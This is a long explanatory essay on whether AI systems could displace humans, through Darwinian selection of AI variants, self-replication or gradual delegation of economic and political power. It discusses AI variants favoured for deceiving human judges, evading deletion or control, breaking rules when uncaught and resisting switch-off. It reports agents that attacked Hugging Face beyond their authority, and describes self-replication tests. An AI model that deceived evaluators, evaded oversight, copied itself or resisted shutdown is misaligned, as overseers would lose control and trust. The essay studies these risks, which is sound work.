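The American geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety points out that none of these conditions depends on DNA. He gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users to better rivals such as Chrome. Microsoft issued the browser's last version in 2022 and now promotes one that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

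What counts as a copy is less obvious in AI. A chatbot leaves no offspring when it answers a question, but the material from which people assemble such systems persists. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) mentions much of this material.

| What persists | How it varies | Who usually decides whether it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a network learns in training | Further training, or merging two models | The developer, or anybody once the weights are public |
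| Adapters, small add-ons that adjust a model for one purpose | Training on new examples | Companies and hobbyists |
| Prompts, memories and tools | Rewriting, by people or by the system itself | Whoever runs the system |
| Designs, training data and methods | Researchers' changes, increasingly with AI help | Competing laboratories |

As the last row shows, even a model that a company trains from scratch inherits something from its predecessors. Rana and Singh would check five things about a system: whether it can start new instances of itself, whether its changes persist, whether it can vary, whether anything rewards some variants over others, and whether it can act on the outside world. People still do the copying for most current systems. Lewontin's conditions allow for this, since farm animals also meet them even though people control their breeding.

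### A variant that starts at 1 per cent

Suppose that 1 per cent of a population of AI agents have some change that leads people to copy them 10 per cent more often than the rest in each round. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses the standard rule for such cases, in which a variant's new share is its old share multiplied by its rate of reproduction and divided by the population's average rate. If x is the old share, then

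new share = 1.1x ÷ (1.1x + 1 − x)

After one round, 1 per cent has become only 1.099 per cent. But the ratio of the variant to everything else grows by a factor of 1.1 every time. It starts at 1 to 99, so the two are equal when

1.1^n = 99, or n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 48

The variant makes up half the population after about 48 rounds and 99 per cent after about 96. Reaching half takes about half a century if each round lasts a year, or about seven weeks if each lasts a day.

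This calculation shows one kind of AI system replacing another and does not include humans. Labradors could similarly replace poodles in a country without any loss to dog owners. The variant's share could rise even if the total number of AI systems fell.

Humans lose something only if several more premises hold. The successful trait has to be bad for people, and it may be harmless, such as making fewer mistakes. The systems have to need things that people also need, because a competitor pushes out an incumbent only where their needs overlap. People must also be unable or unwilling to stop the copying. And if the systems are to outlast people, they must be able to maintain themselves. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay from a biologist's point of view, treats this last premise as decisive. It describes a meeting at which the computer scientists Marvin Minsky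 and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay argues that computers cannot do this unless they learn to replicate completely without human help and keep getting better at it.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks tries to supply most of the missing premises. First, he expects many AI systems rather than one dominant system, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will adapt their systems accordingly.

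Competition then reduces supervision. A company checks its system's work carefully at first. The checks cost money, so after months without a correction the company drops them, and rivals that keep checking fall behind.

To show which systems do best under light supervision, Hendrycks compares an agent forbidden to break the law with one forbidden only to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can and more, so on average it should earn more for its owner. He expects similar advantages for systems that appear more useful than they are, gather resources, or are hard to switch off. For example, a system tied into a company's daily operations is more likely to still be running in ten years than one that is easy to remove.

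Finally, AI systems begin to design their successors. People then have less influence over each new generation, and the generations become very short. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build safe ones, because the others will outcompete them.

He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the behaviour is intended. Lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals are selfish in this sense, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. He also says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly. Under such a broad definition, a mechanical loom might be selfish too, and selfish machines could spread widely without threatening humanity's central position.

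The comparison of the two agents also leaves out trust. An agent that breaks the law when it can get away with it has more options on any given day, but its owner may face fines, and customers may refuse to give it access to their bank accounts. Which agent spreads depends on how often people detect the offences and how they respond. OpenAI selected against a disobedient system when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, at considerable cost to itself.

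Hendrycks's best historical evidence is developers' switch to neural networks, which perform better than earlier AI programs but which nobody fully understands. Engineers could inspect and explain the rules of those earlier programs, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. The switch is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but weaker evidence that they will give up obedience, because customers count obedience as part of performance.

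Deception may be different, because human judges can mistake it for performance. In Harris's model, AI systems design their descendants while humans decide how much computing power each line receives. If a system's success depends on both its real ability and its skill at deceiving the judges, selection favours both. Suppose one version does work worth 10 units, while another does work worth 9 but misleads the judges into crediting it with 11. If the judges allocate copies in proportion to these scores, the worse system has a 10 per cent advantage and grows from about 1 per cent of the population to half in 48 rounds. A version that combined the first system's ability with the second's skill at deception would score 12 and outcompete both.

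Harris suggests rewarding systems for their results on well-defined computational tasks, which leave less room for impressing a judge. Fitness need not rise at all in his model, which is a reason for caution about evolutionary forecasts in general. A program might design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. Fitness reaches the highest attainable level only under further assumptions, including that every system has some chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself.

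### Evolvable AI and escape from control

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a related argument in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They wrote about evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment that nobody controls.

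The second setting already exists on a small scale in Tierra, an experiment in digital evolution where small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without human direction. Parasites evolved among them, and so did parasites of those parasites. The programs ran in a sealed environment, but nobody had designed them to exploit one another.

The three authors do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that do not affect whether they can be controlled, such as the taste of their milk. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap in ability that lets humans stay in control. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a release from Müller and Szathmáry's side, adds that an organism need not be clever to do harm. The rabies virus, for example, has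 no brain but manipulates mammals.

They also argue that any attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape it, unless the control is perfect. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that in every round people find and delete a share d of all the copies they are able to detect, and that a few copies are undetectable. Relative to the others, the undetectable copies then multiply by a factor of

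1 ÷ (1 − d)

Stricter control gives AI systems a greater advantage for evading it. If people delete 20 per cent of systems, those that can escape deletion have a 25 per cent advantage over those that can't, and if people delete 90 per cent, the advantage is tenfold.

Strict control is still useful, because deleting 90 per cent of copies leaves far fewer in which an evasive variant could arise. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one drug still dies from the others, and resistance to all of them rarely appears together. Several independent controls on AI systems could work in the same way, although they would protect less well against a system that could study them and plan how to evade them.

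AI evolution could also be much faster than biological evolution. An AI system can pass on anything it stores, whereas an animal cannot genetically pass on what it learns. An AI system can also acquire components from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from very different lineages instead of relying on the right mutation to occur. Similarly, a language model might predict which function it lacks, then find code that provides it.

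*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three kinds of evolution mathematically. In the first, behaviour is fixed at birth and only selection changes the population. In the second, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned. In the third, they also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, the third kind adapts fastest and the first slowest.

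Speed is no guarantee of the right direction. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation, and a population grows fastest if the share choosing the first action, f, equals the chance p that this action succeeds. Otherwise it loses growth in every generation:

loss = p × ln(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

Suppose p is 80 per cent, but the system tests its variants against a mistaken target of 60 per cent. Once it reaches that target, the loss is about 0.09 a generation, and after ten generations the population is about 40 per cent of the size it could have been. Testing more variants brings the system to the wrong target sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. Harris's objective tests would have the same weakness if they measured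 the wrong thing.

Müller and his co-authors argue that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert some that people cannot live without. This follows only if the replicator can keep growing. Copying software takes seconds, but every copy needs a chip to run on, and people still make the chips. Escaped systems would therefore compete first with other software for existing computers. They would threaten supplies of food or household electricity only if they could build more hardware themselves or get people to build it for them.

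The authors' main safeguard is to keep AI reproduction under centralised human control, which they say must be "absolute and complete". Such control is already impossible for models with public weights, since anybody with suitable computers can copy them. Rana and Singh propose narrower rules. Developers would keep lineage records of prompts, memories, adapters and merges, and would release a system only if it could not obtain cloud computing or deploy itself unsupervised. Every variant would also carry a signature that the developer could revoke. These rules would not stop somebody determined to break them, but an inspector could check whether a company was following them.

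### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but denies that it is close. He wrote *The Selfish Machine* with Simon Friederich in reply to Hendrycks, and *PNAS* published his commentary on the evolvable AI paper in July 2026. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* sets out his argument at greater length.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that an animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and feral if it escapes and regains its autonomy. House cats, most of which roam unsupervised, are only partly domesticated. By this standard, present AI systems are thoroughly domesticated, and companies, regulators and customers all press for them to be helpful and obedient.

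The Darwin Gödel Machine is a disputed case. In this experimental system, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the more successful versions produce further versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see such techniques as moving gradually towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that success here largely means scoring well on two collections of coding problems that humans chose. He seems right about this system, since its agents propose the changes but people set the test that determines which ones survive.

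The two sides also disagree about models with public weights, which thousands of people modify for their own purposes. Müller and his co-authors say this resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry says it resembles the way people have always bred plants and animals, with countless farmers following their own preferences and no central plan. On his view, even a criminal who trains a model to attack computers is a breeder. This is a fair point about what causes the models' traits, but it is less reassuring about control, because no breeder in such a system can recall what another has released.

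Boudry also doubts that selecting for intelligence undermines obedience. Over several decades, chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could write code and send messages. Those agents exceeded their authority without a long history of wild evolution. Their case shows that domestication can leave a system poorly controlled, though it does not show that the agents had evolved to be selfish.

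*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), published in *PNAS* on 2 July, argues that breeders of complex systems can judge them only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Statistics support the point about rare failures. A system that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

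In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged by appearance for thousands of years, knowing nothing of genetics. That worked because each failure did little harm. A vicious dog might injure several people before its owner had it put down, whereas a single failure by a widely used AI system could do far more damage before anyone responded.

Boudry and Harris also disagree about deception. Boudry argues that a deceptive moth's genes leave more copies when the deception works, while a language model already in use gains nothing of the kind. Developers train against deceptive behaviour when they notice it, so any effect on its spread should be negative. Harris's model assumes that deception helps. Both could be true, since developers penalise the deception they detect but may reward the deception they miss, for example by building the next version from the one that misled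 them. The net effect therefore depends on how much deception they miss, which nobody can measure directly.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a deeper reason to think that current systems lack selfish drives. Organisms die unless they keep feeding and repairing themselves, and natural selection has given them internal guides that help them do this. An animal's sense of taste, for example, makes it spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Language models do nothing to keep themselves in existence. They produce outputs for people, and their goals come from users' requests. On this view, a model lasts as long as somebody finds it useful, so competition between models should favour usefulness over self-preservation.

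This explains well why a chatbot does not fear being switched off. But if drives come from selection, AI systems could also acquire them by reproducing on their own for long enough. Boudry concedes this, and even thinks it plausible that some AI systems will go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose.

Boudry still does not expect a catastrophe. Computer viruses have fought an arms race with security software for decades without infecting every machine, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could help to hunt the feral ones. The comparison with parasites is the weakest of these arguments. A parasite that kills its hosts too quickly loses its means of spreading, but feral AI would face the same restraint only while it needed people to run the power stations and replace the chips. Boudry himself notes that early humans were an exception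 among predators, driving several large animals to extinction.

Both sides want governments to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, so they are closer in practice than their argument suggests. Müller and his colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, as when countries avoided nuclear power and burned more fossil fuel, and the pollution killed tens of thousands of people. His objection applies mainly to broad restrictions on AI, because a ban on releasing self-replicating agents would prevent very little that anyone wants.

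### How close AI systems are to copying themselves

A system cannot go feral unless it can reproduce without help. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and another in which language models broke into other computers and installed copies there. They acknowledge that neither result came from evolution, but argue that such abilities make evolution possible.

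The UK AI Security Institute tests the component skills separately, including obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of the system that stores them, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. In its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, the best of five models scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 types of task when it had ten attempts at each. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

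In December 2025 the Institute reported that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60 per cent of its self-replication tests, compared with about 5 per cent for the models of 2023. It added that the models would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Real-world defenders notice unusual activity, and providers of computing power expect payment. However, the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than those the Institute tested.

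A low success rate would offer little protection if each copy could make many attempts. As with an infectious disease, the population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one lasting copy before somebody shuts it down. If an attempt succeeds 13 per cent of the time and each copy can make five attempts, the average is 0.65 and the population dies out. With ten attempts, the average is 1.3 and the population grows. Quick detection, which limits the number of attempts, could therefore matter as much as the difficulty of any single step.

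Identical copies of a fixed program could spread and cause a serious outbreak without evolving. They would get better at surviving only if they changed and their successors inherited the changes.

### Whether humans and AI could become one unit

In a major evolutionary transition, units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, two microbes fused to form the complex cell, and single cells formed animals and plants. Szathmáry and the British biologist John Maynard Smith set out the idea in a 1995 book, which also counted changes in how life stores and transmits information as major transitions. Szathmáry now warns of a transition in which evolvable AI will "replace or at least dominate humans". Humans would not become part of the new unit, so this could count as a major transition only if it changed how life stores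 and transmits information.

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in *PNAS* in 2025 that growing interdependence could instead turn humans and AI into a single individual, on which selection acts as a whole (opening passage, in Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this with the fusion of two microbes and describes the idea as still speculative.

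Interdependence alone would not make humans and AI a single unit of selection. Farmers and wheat depend on each other but reproduce separately. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey reserves the term "major evolutionary transition" for changes that create a new, clearly defined unit of selection. For humans and AI to form such a unit, they would have to reproduce together. One way would be for parents to pass the contents of their AI devices to their children's devices, so that children inherited their parents' assistants as well as their genes.

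These inherited assistants would have to differ between families, keep their differences over generations, and affect how many children a family raised. An assistant that helped its family raise more children would then spread because the family did, and selection would favour combinations of people and AI that worked well together.

AI now spreads in almost the opposite way. A company sends the same update to millions of unrelated people, and an assistant's success depends on sales. An assistant could become universal even if it led its users to have half as many children, just as an infection can spread while harming its hosts. This kind of selection does not bring the interests of AI and its users together.

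Shared inheritance would also be slow. A combination of humans and AI that had a 10 per cent advantage and began in 1 per cent of families would still need 48 rounds to reach half of them. Each round would now be a human generation of about 25 years, so this would take about 1,200 years. Companies replace their models within months, so unless families kept their assistants largely separate from this commercial competition, the AI half of the pair would change beyond recognition long before selection on the pair had much effect. Selection among larger groups, such as companies or countries that use AI in different ways, might be faster, but researchers would first have to establish what counts as a group's offspring.

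Replacement means that AI systems and humans remain separate and one grows at the expense of the other. If they merged instead, neither could reproduce without the other, so AI systems could not gain by eliminating people. People would then be much better protected than if they were only useful to AI systems, as bees are to humans.

A merger of humans and AI would not necessarily leave people in charge. Mitochondria have survived inside other cells for well over a billion years, but most of their genes have moved to the cell nucleus or disappeared, and they can no longer live alone. A merged unit might similarly hold the centre of the ecosystem while its human part had little control over it. Merging also does not end all conflict between the parts. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the production of pollen. Selection can favour these genes because mitochondria usually pass to the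 next generation only through seeds.

According to a press release on Rainey and Hochberg's paper, carried by the German press service idw, many past transitions involved "a loss of autonomy", and whether humans and AI merge will depend less on technology than on societies, governments and institutions. Unlike the microbes in past transitions, people can influence the outcome. Parents could decline to pass their AI assistants on to their children, or a law could require every child's device to start blank. Either would keep the two lines of descent separate.

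## How humans could lose the position by delegating to AI

Humans could lose the position even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Companies, governments and private users would hand over work one task at a time because a machine did it better or more cheaply, and none of them would mean to give up control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could leave humanity permanently without influence.

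Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to do their work, pay their taxes and pass on their ideas, so they cannot neglect human needs for long without harming themselves. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is underrated because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could manage without people.

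### From a cheaper audit to lost influence

In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Money mostly passes from firms to their workers, and back to firms that make what people want.

An imaginary auditing firm shows how AI could break this circuit. The firm first lets an AI system draft its reports, which staff check. Competition then leads the firm to check less and less, as Hendrycks predicts. Students expect the work to disappear and train for something else, and the firm stops hiring juniors. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Ten years later, few people can check an audit, even if a client wants it checked. Employers also have to pay taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but few equivalents apply to AI.

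Next, the firm lets the system choose suppliers, hire and invest, because it reacts to markets faster than the partners do. Other industries do the same. People earn less from work and have less to spend, so companies turn to richer customers, such as other companies building data centres. A strike no longer stops production, and a boycott costs a company little if most of its customers are automated businesses. People have now lost much of their influence over what the economy produces, although nobody intended this and every step saved somebody money.

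People might get no warning from wages. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, firms may reduce their human share continuously, or a whole industry may switch to AI once AI production becomes cheaper. Unemployment could therefore rise gradually and then jump.

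People could lose their position without becoming poorer. Suppose they direct 95 per cent of all spending and AI systems the other 5 per cent, and human spending grows by 2 per cent a year while AI spending grows by 15 per cent. After 30 years, people spend about 1.8 times as much as before, but their share of the total has fallen to about 34 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford what they need.

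### How one loss could lead to another

A government could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or similar sources and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. AI could also remove other limits on governments. Automated police might not refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI systems might write laws too complicated for citizens to challenge without AI help.

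People could still try to organise resistance through culture. Until now, ideas have needed people to sustain them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, journalists wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the case shows that machines can help a cultural pattern persist.

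Losses in one system could then cause losses in another. A company that profits from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which may bring looser rules, friendlier public opinion and more automation.

How far this goes depends on the strength of each link, for which the paper gives no figures. Suppose that each point of economic influence people lose costs them 0.5 points of political influence, and that each point of political influence they lose costs them another 0.8 points of economic influence. One trip round the loop multiplies a loss by 0.4, so an initial economic loss of 10 points grows to

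10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17

and then stops. If each trip multiplied the loss by more than 1, it would keep growing until people had no influence left.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that increases the risk. He expects people to organise against changes that threaten them, often before the technology has arrived. Following the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. In the calculation above, such resistance would weaken the links and might keep the loss small.

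He is right that this is a serious omission. The paper discusses protest mainly to explain how AI could help governments suppress it. Resistance would be much more effective while strikes still hurt employers and soldiers are still human.

### The comparison with working horses

Horses are the usual example of workers that technology made redundant. Figures in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) imply that the number of American horses and mules fell by about 3 per cent a year from 1920 to 1940, 6 per cent a year in the 1940s and 10 per cent a year from 1950 to 1958. About a third of farms still used horses or mules for some work in 1956, but two-thirds of those farms used them for fewer than ten days that year.

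Inventions before the internal combustion engine increased the demand for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that canals and other innovations made each horse more productive, and that horses found new work when railways took over some of their old tasks. Demand held up until the internal combustion engine could replace horses at nearly everything. People have also found new work after every earlier wave of automation, but the example of horses shows that this pattern can end when a technology can do nearly all of the work.

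Horse numbers fell partly because owners bred fewer of them. *Decline of Horses*, a 1920s newspaper report, said that about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. Slaughter became more important later. Of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms, inspected plants turned 6 per cent into animal food in 1940 and nearly half in 1956, according to Csorba. The American Museum of Natural History's *An Enduring Bond* says that horse numbers in the United States and Canada eventually rose again, and that people now keep horses more for companionship and recreation.

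Humans have protections that horses lacked. They decide whether to have children, and they can own machines, vote and go to court. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) adds three economic differences. Engines were better than horses by a similar margin at every task horses did, whereas AI's advantage over people varies greatly between tasks, so people can specialise where the gap is smallest. People can also use new technology, as farmers use tractors, and the owners of AI will spend some of their income on things that other people produce.

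Tabarrok accepts that none of this guarantees high wages. If AI tools let a worker produce three times as much but the price of the product falls to a fifth, her earnings drop to 60 per cent of what they were. He would worry more if robots of human-like intelligence replaced many workers without adding much to economic growth.

Ownership, votes and law are the best reasons to expect people to do better than horses did, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these protections to weaken. Shares in an AI company are valuable only while courts enforce the owner's rights, and those courts belong to a state that may need its citizens less and less. Being needed would not by itself keep people in charge, since farmers once relied on horses and still rely on bees without giving them any say.

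### Whether all humans would lose power

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), asks when humans were ever in control. He also sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against people. Any individual would be nearly powerless if society united against him, but societies rarely do this except to extreme criminals. Cowen thinks Chinese and American AI systems are equally unlikely to unite, and he expects many people to own AI and keep one another in check.

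His point about collusion does not answer the paper's argument, because Kulveit and colleagues describe rivals that each automate to keep up with the others. More owners could mean more such competition. His question about control is harder to dismiss. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly points out that the paper's framework depends on institutions already serving people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If institutions serve people badly now, people have less influence to lose and are less able to resist losing it.

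The researcher Tom Davidson makes a more detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that human wages may disappear, but asks who would receive the income instead. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can use AI advisers to invest it. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments can tax anything above that. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their owners do not share. He guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

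Replies to his post that defend the paper argue that people can keep formal ownership but lose control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he no longer decides how much they collect or how to spend it. Another reply points out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. People who live entirely on capital are also more vulnerable to theft or confiscation, because they cannot go back to earning wages.

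A commenter objects that English kings did not lose their power slowly and unnoticed. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of people giving up power without noticing, though it is a good example of formal authority outlasting real power.

Davidson's outcome would be bad for most people but would not displace humanity. If a few hundred people used obedient AI systems to run the world, nearly everyone else would lose their influence, but humans would still hold the central position. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires those few hundred people to lose control. One reply is that leaders might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting their AI systems take over afterwards, and rivals who refused such bargains would fall behind. This is possible, but it requires nearly everyone with power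 to make the same choice.

Davidson also expects people to respond as the problem develops, because gradual change gives them time to understand it. To respond, they would need to know how much influence they had already lost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, its unsupervised spending, and the proportion of major business decisions it makes.

### How far delegation has gone in 2026

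The highest figures come from AI companies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it benefits commercially if people believe them.

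AI can write most of the code without doing most of the useful work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

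AI's share of work is much lower in the wider economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent.

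Employment has changed mainly for young workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than among their peers. This resembles the auditing firm that stops hiring juniors. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring may also have contributed to the gap. Most of these workers still face competition from other people who use AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with people using AI before they compete with autonomous systems.

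AI uses a small share of the world's electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These figures cover all data centre use, including email and video as well as AI. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Running at full power all year, it would use about 8 terawatt-hours, or 0.03 per cent of the world's electricity.

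These figures show that people are delegating tasks quickly in software and more slowly elsewhere. They are weak evidence about influence, because a company can let AI write all its code and still decide what to build. AI's share of decisions would be the most informative of the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, but the closest figure, Anthropic's 26 per cent, covers one company's research under human supervision.

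### What AI still needs from people

AI systems depend on a long chain of human work. A few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. People mine the metals, lay the cables, replace failed parts and repair the power stations. AI systems also cannot own property or sign contracts in their own name, so a person or company has to do this for them.

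This dependence makes it unlikely for now that humans will be suddenly excluded, since AI systems that eliminated people would soon stop running. It does less to preserve human influence. Cities depend on farmers, but farmers do not govern them, and a technician who refuses to repair a data centre can usually be replaced. Workers would have to act together, as unions do, to use the leverage that this dependence gives people, and a few companies hold much of that leverage. CFG's *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners.

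AI systems' legal dependence on humans could become a formality first. Companies can already own property and sign contracts, so an AI system could run a company while its human directors approved whatever the system proposed. Replacing people in chip factories and power stations would take longer because it requires capable robots as well as software.

### Whether this would be ecological displacement

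People could lose economic and political control long before AI systems took much of the planet's land. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre averaged over the year. At that rate, AI systems using 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than a third of the world's current electricity use, would need about 114,000 square kilometres of panels, slightly more than the area of Bulgaria. The panels would cover an area equal to about 0.2 per cent of the world's farmland, which covers about 48 million square kilometres.

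To cover a tenth of the world's farmland, AI systems would have to use about a thousand times as much electricity as data centres did in 2024. That is ten doublings, which would take about 50 years at the pace the International Energy Agency projected for the rest of this decade. Growth could slow well before then, but Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI systems could eventually compete with people for land. If people and AI systems spent the same proportion of their budgets on land, people's share of land would match their share of spending. In the earlier example, their share of land would fall from 95 to 34 per cent even though people had become richer.

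In one hypothetical future, AI systems direct most land and energy use but have not yet claimed much of either for themselves. Nine billion people live comfortably. The systems decide what each field grows, where power stations go and which forests remain standing. Ministers approve these plans but cannot assess them. Humans and their livestock still make up about 95 per cent of the world's mammals by weight.

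In this scenario, humans keep their position in two of the five senses of "centre", weight and moral importance. Their influence on other species and control over the direction of change have mostly passed to AI. The fifth sense, the use of plant growth, is harder to assign. If the grass that cattle eat counts as human consumption because people control the cattle, the crops that people eat might count as AI consumption if AI controlled the farms.

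Humans still hold the central position in this world if a government can reject a plan, obtain a different one and have it carried out. If the government can only delay or rename the plan, humans have lost that position, although they could remain well fed and numerous for centuries.

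## Whether the premise deserves a place among serious long-run scenarios

Planners can work through only a few scenarios in detail, so the displacement premise must be weighed against wars, pandemics and economic collapse. Its supporters can argue that the present order will not last, that earlier dominant groups lost their position, that humanity is unlikely to be near the beginning of its history, and that a permanent loss would matter even if it were improbable.

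### Whether the present order can last

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) consider how civilisation might develop over the entire time it could exist. They think it is unlikely to stay in anything like its present form. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and major extinctions happen often enough that today's civilisation would probably not survive a billion years. They also expect some major transformation relatively soon, because technology and society are changing so quickly.

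Small risks add up over long periods. If humans had a 0.1 per cent chance of losing their central position in each century, they would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping it for 10,000 years, a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for 100,000 years, and about one chance in 22,000 of keeping it for a million years.

Baum and colleagues also warn that human dominance may seem more secure than it is to people living through it. The history of farming is an example. People have had roughly their present mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years, but they began to farm only in the current warm period, which started about 10,000 years ago and has had an unusually stable climate. If farming needed that stability, humans owe part of their dominance to a climate they did not create.

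However, the present order could end without ending human dominance. Baum and colleagues give farming and industry as examples of past transformations, and both increased humanity's control of the planet. A catastrophe that ended farming would weaken humans without replacing them. Baum and colleagues also count any civilisation that descends from present-day people as human, even one led by robots, so in some of the futures where their "human civilization" survives, humans have been displaced. Their argument gives good reason to question whether humans will always be at the centre, but little indication of what might replace them or when.

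### How long species and dominant groups last

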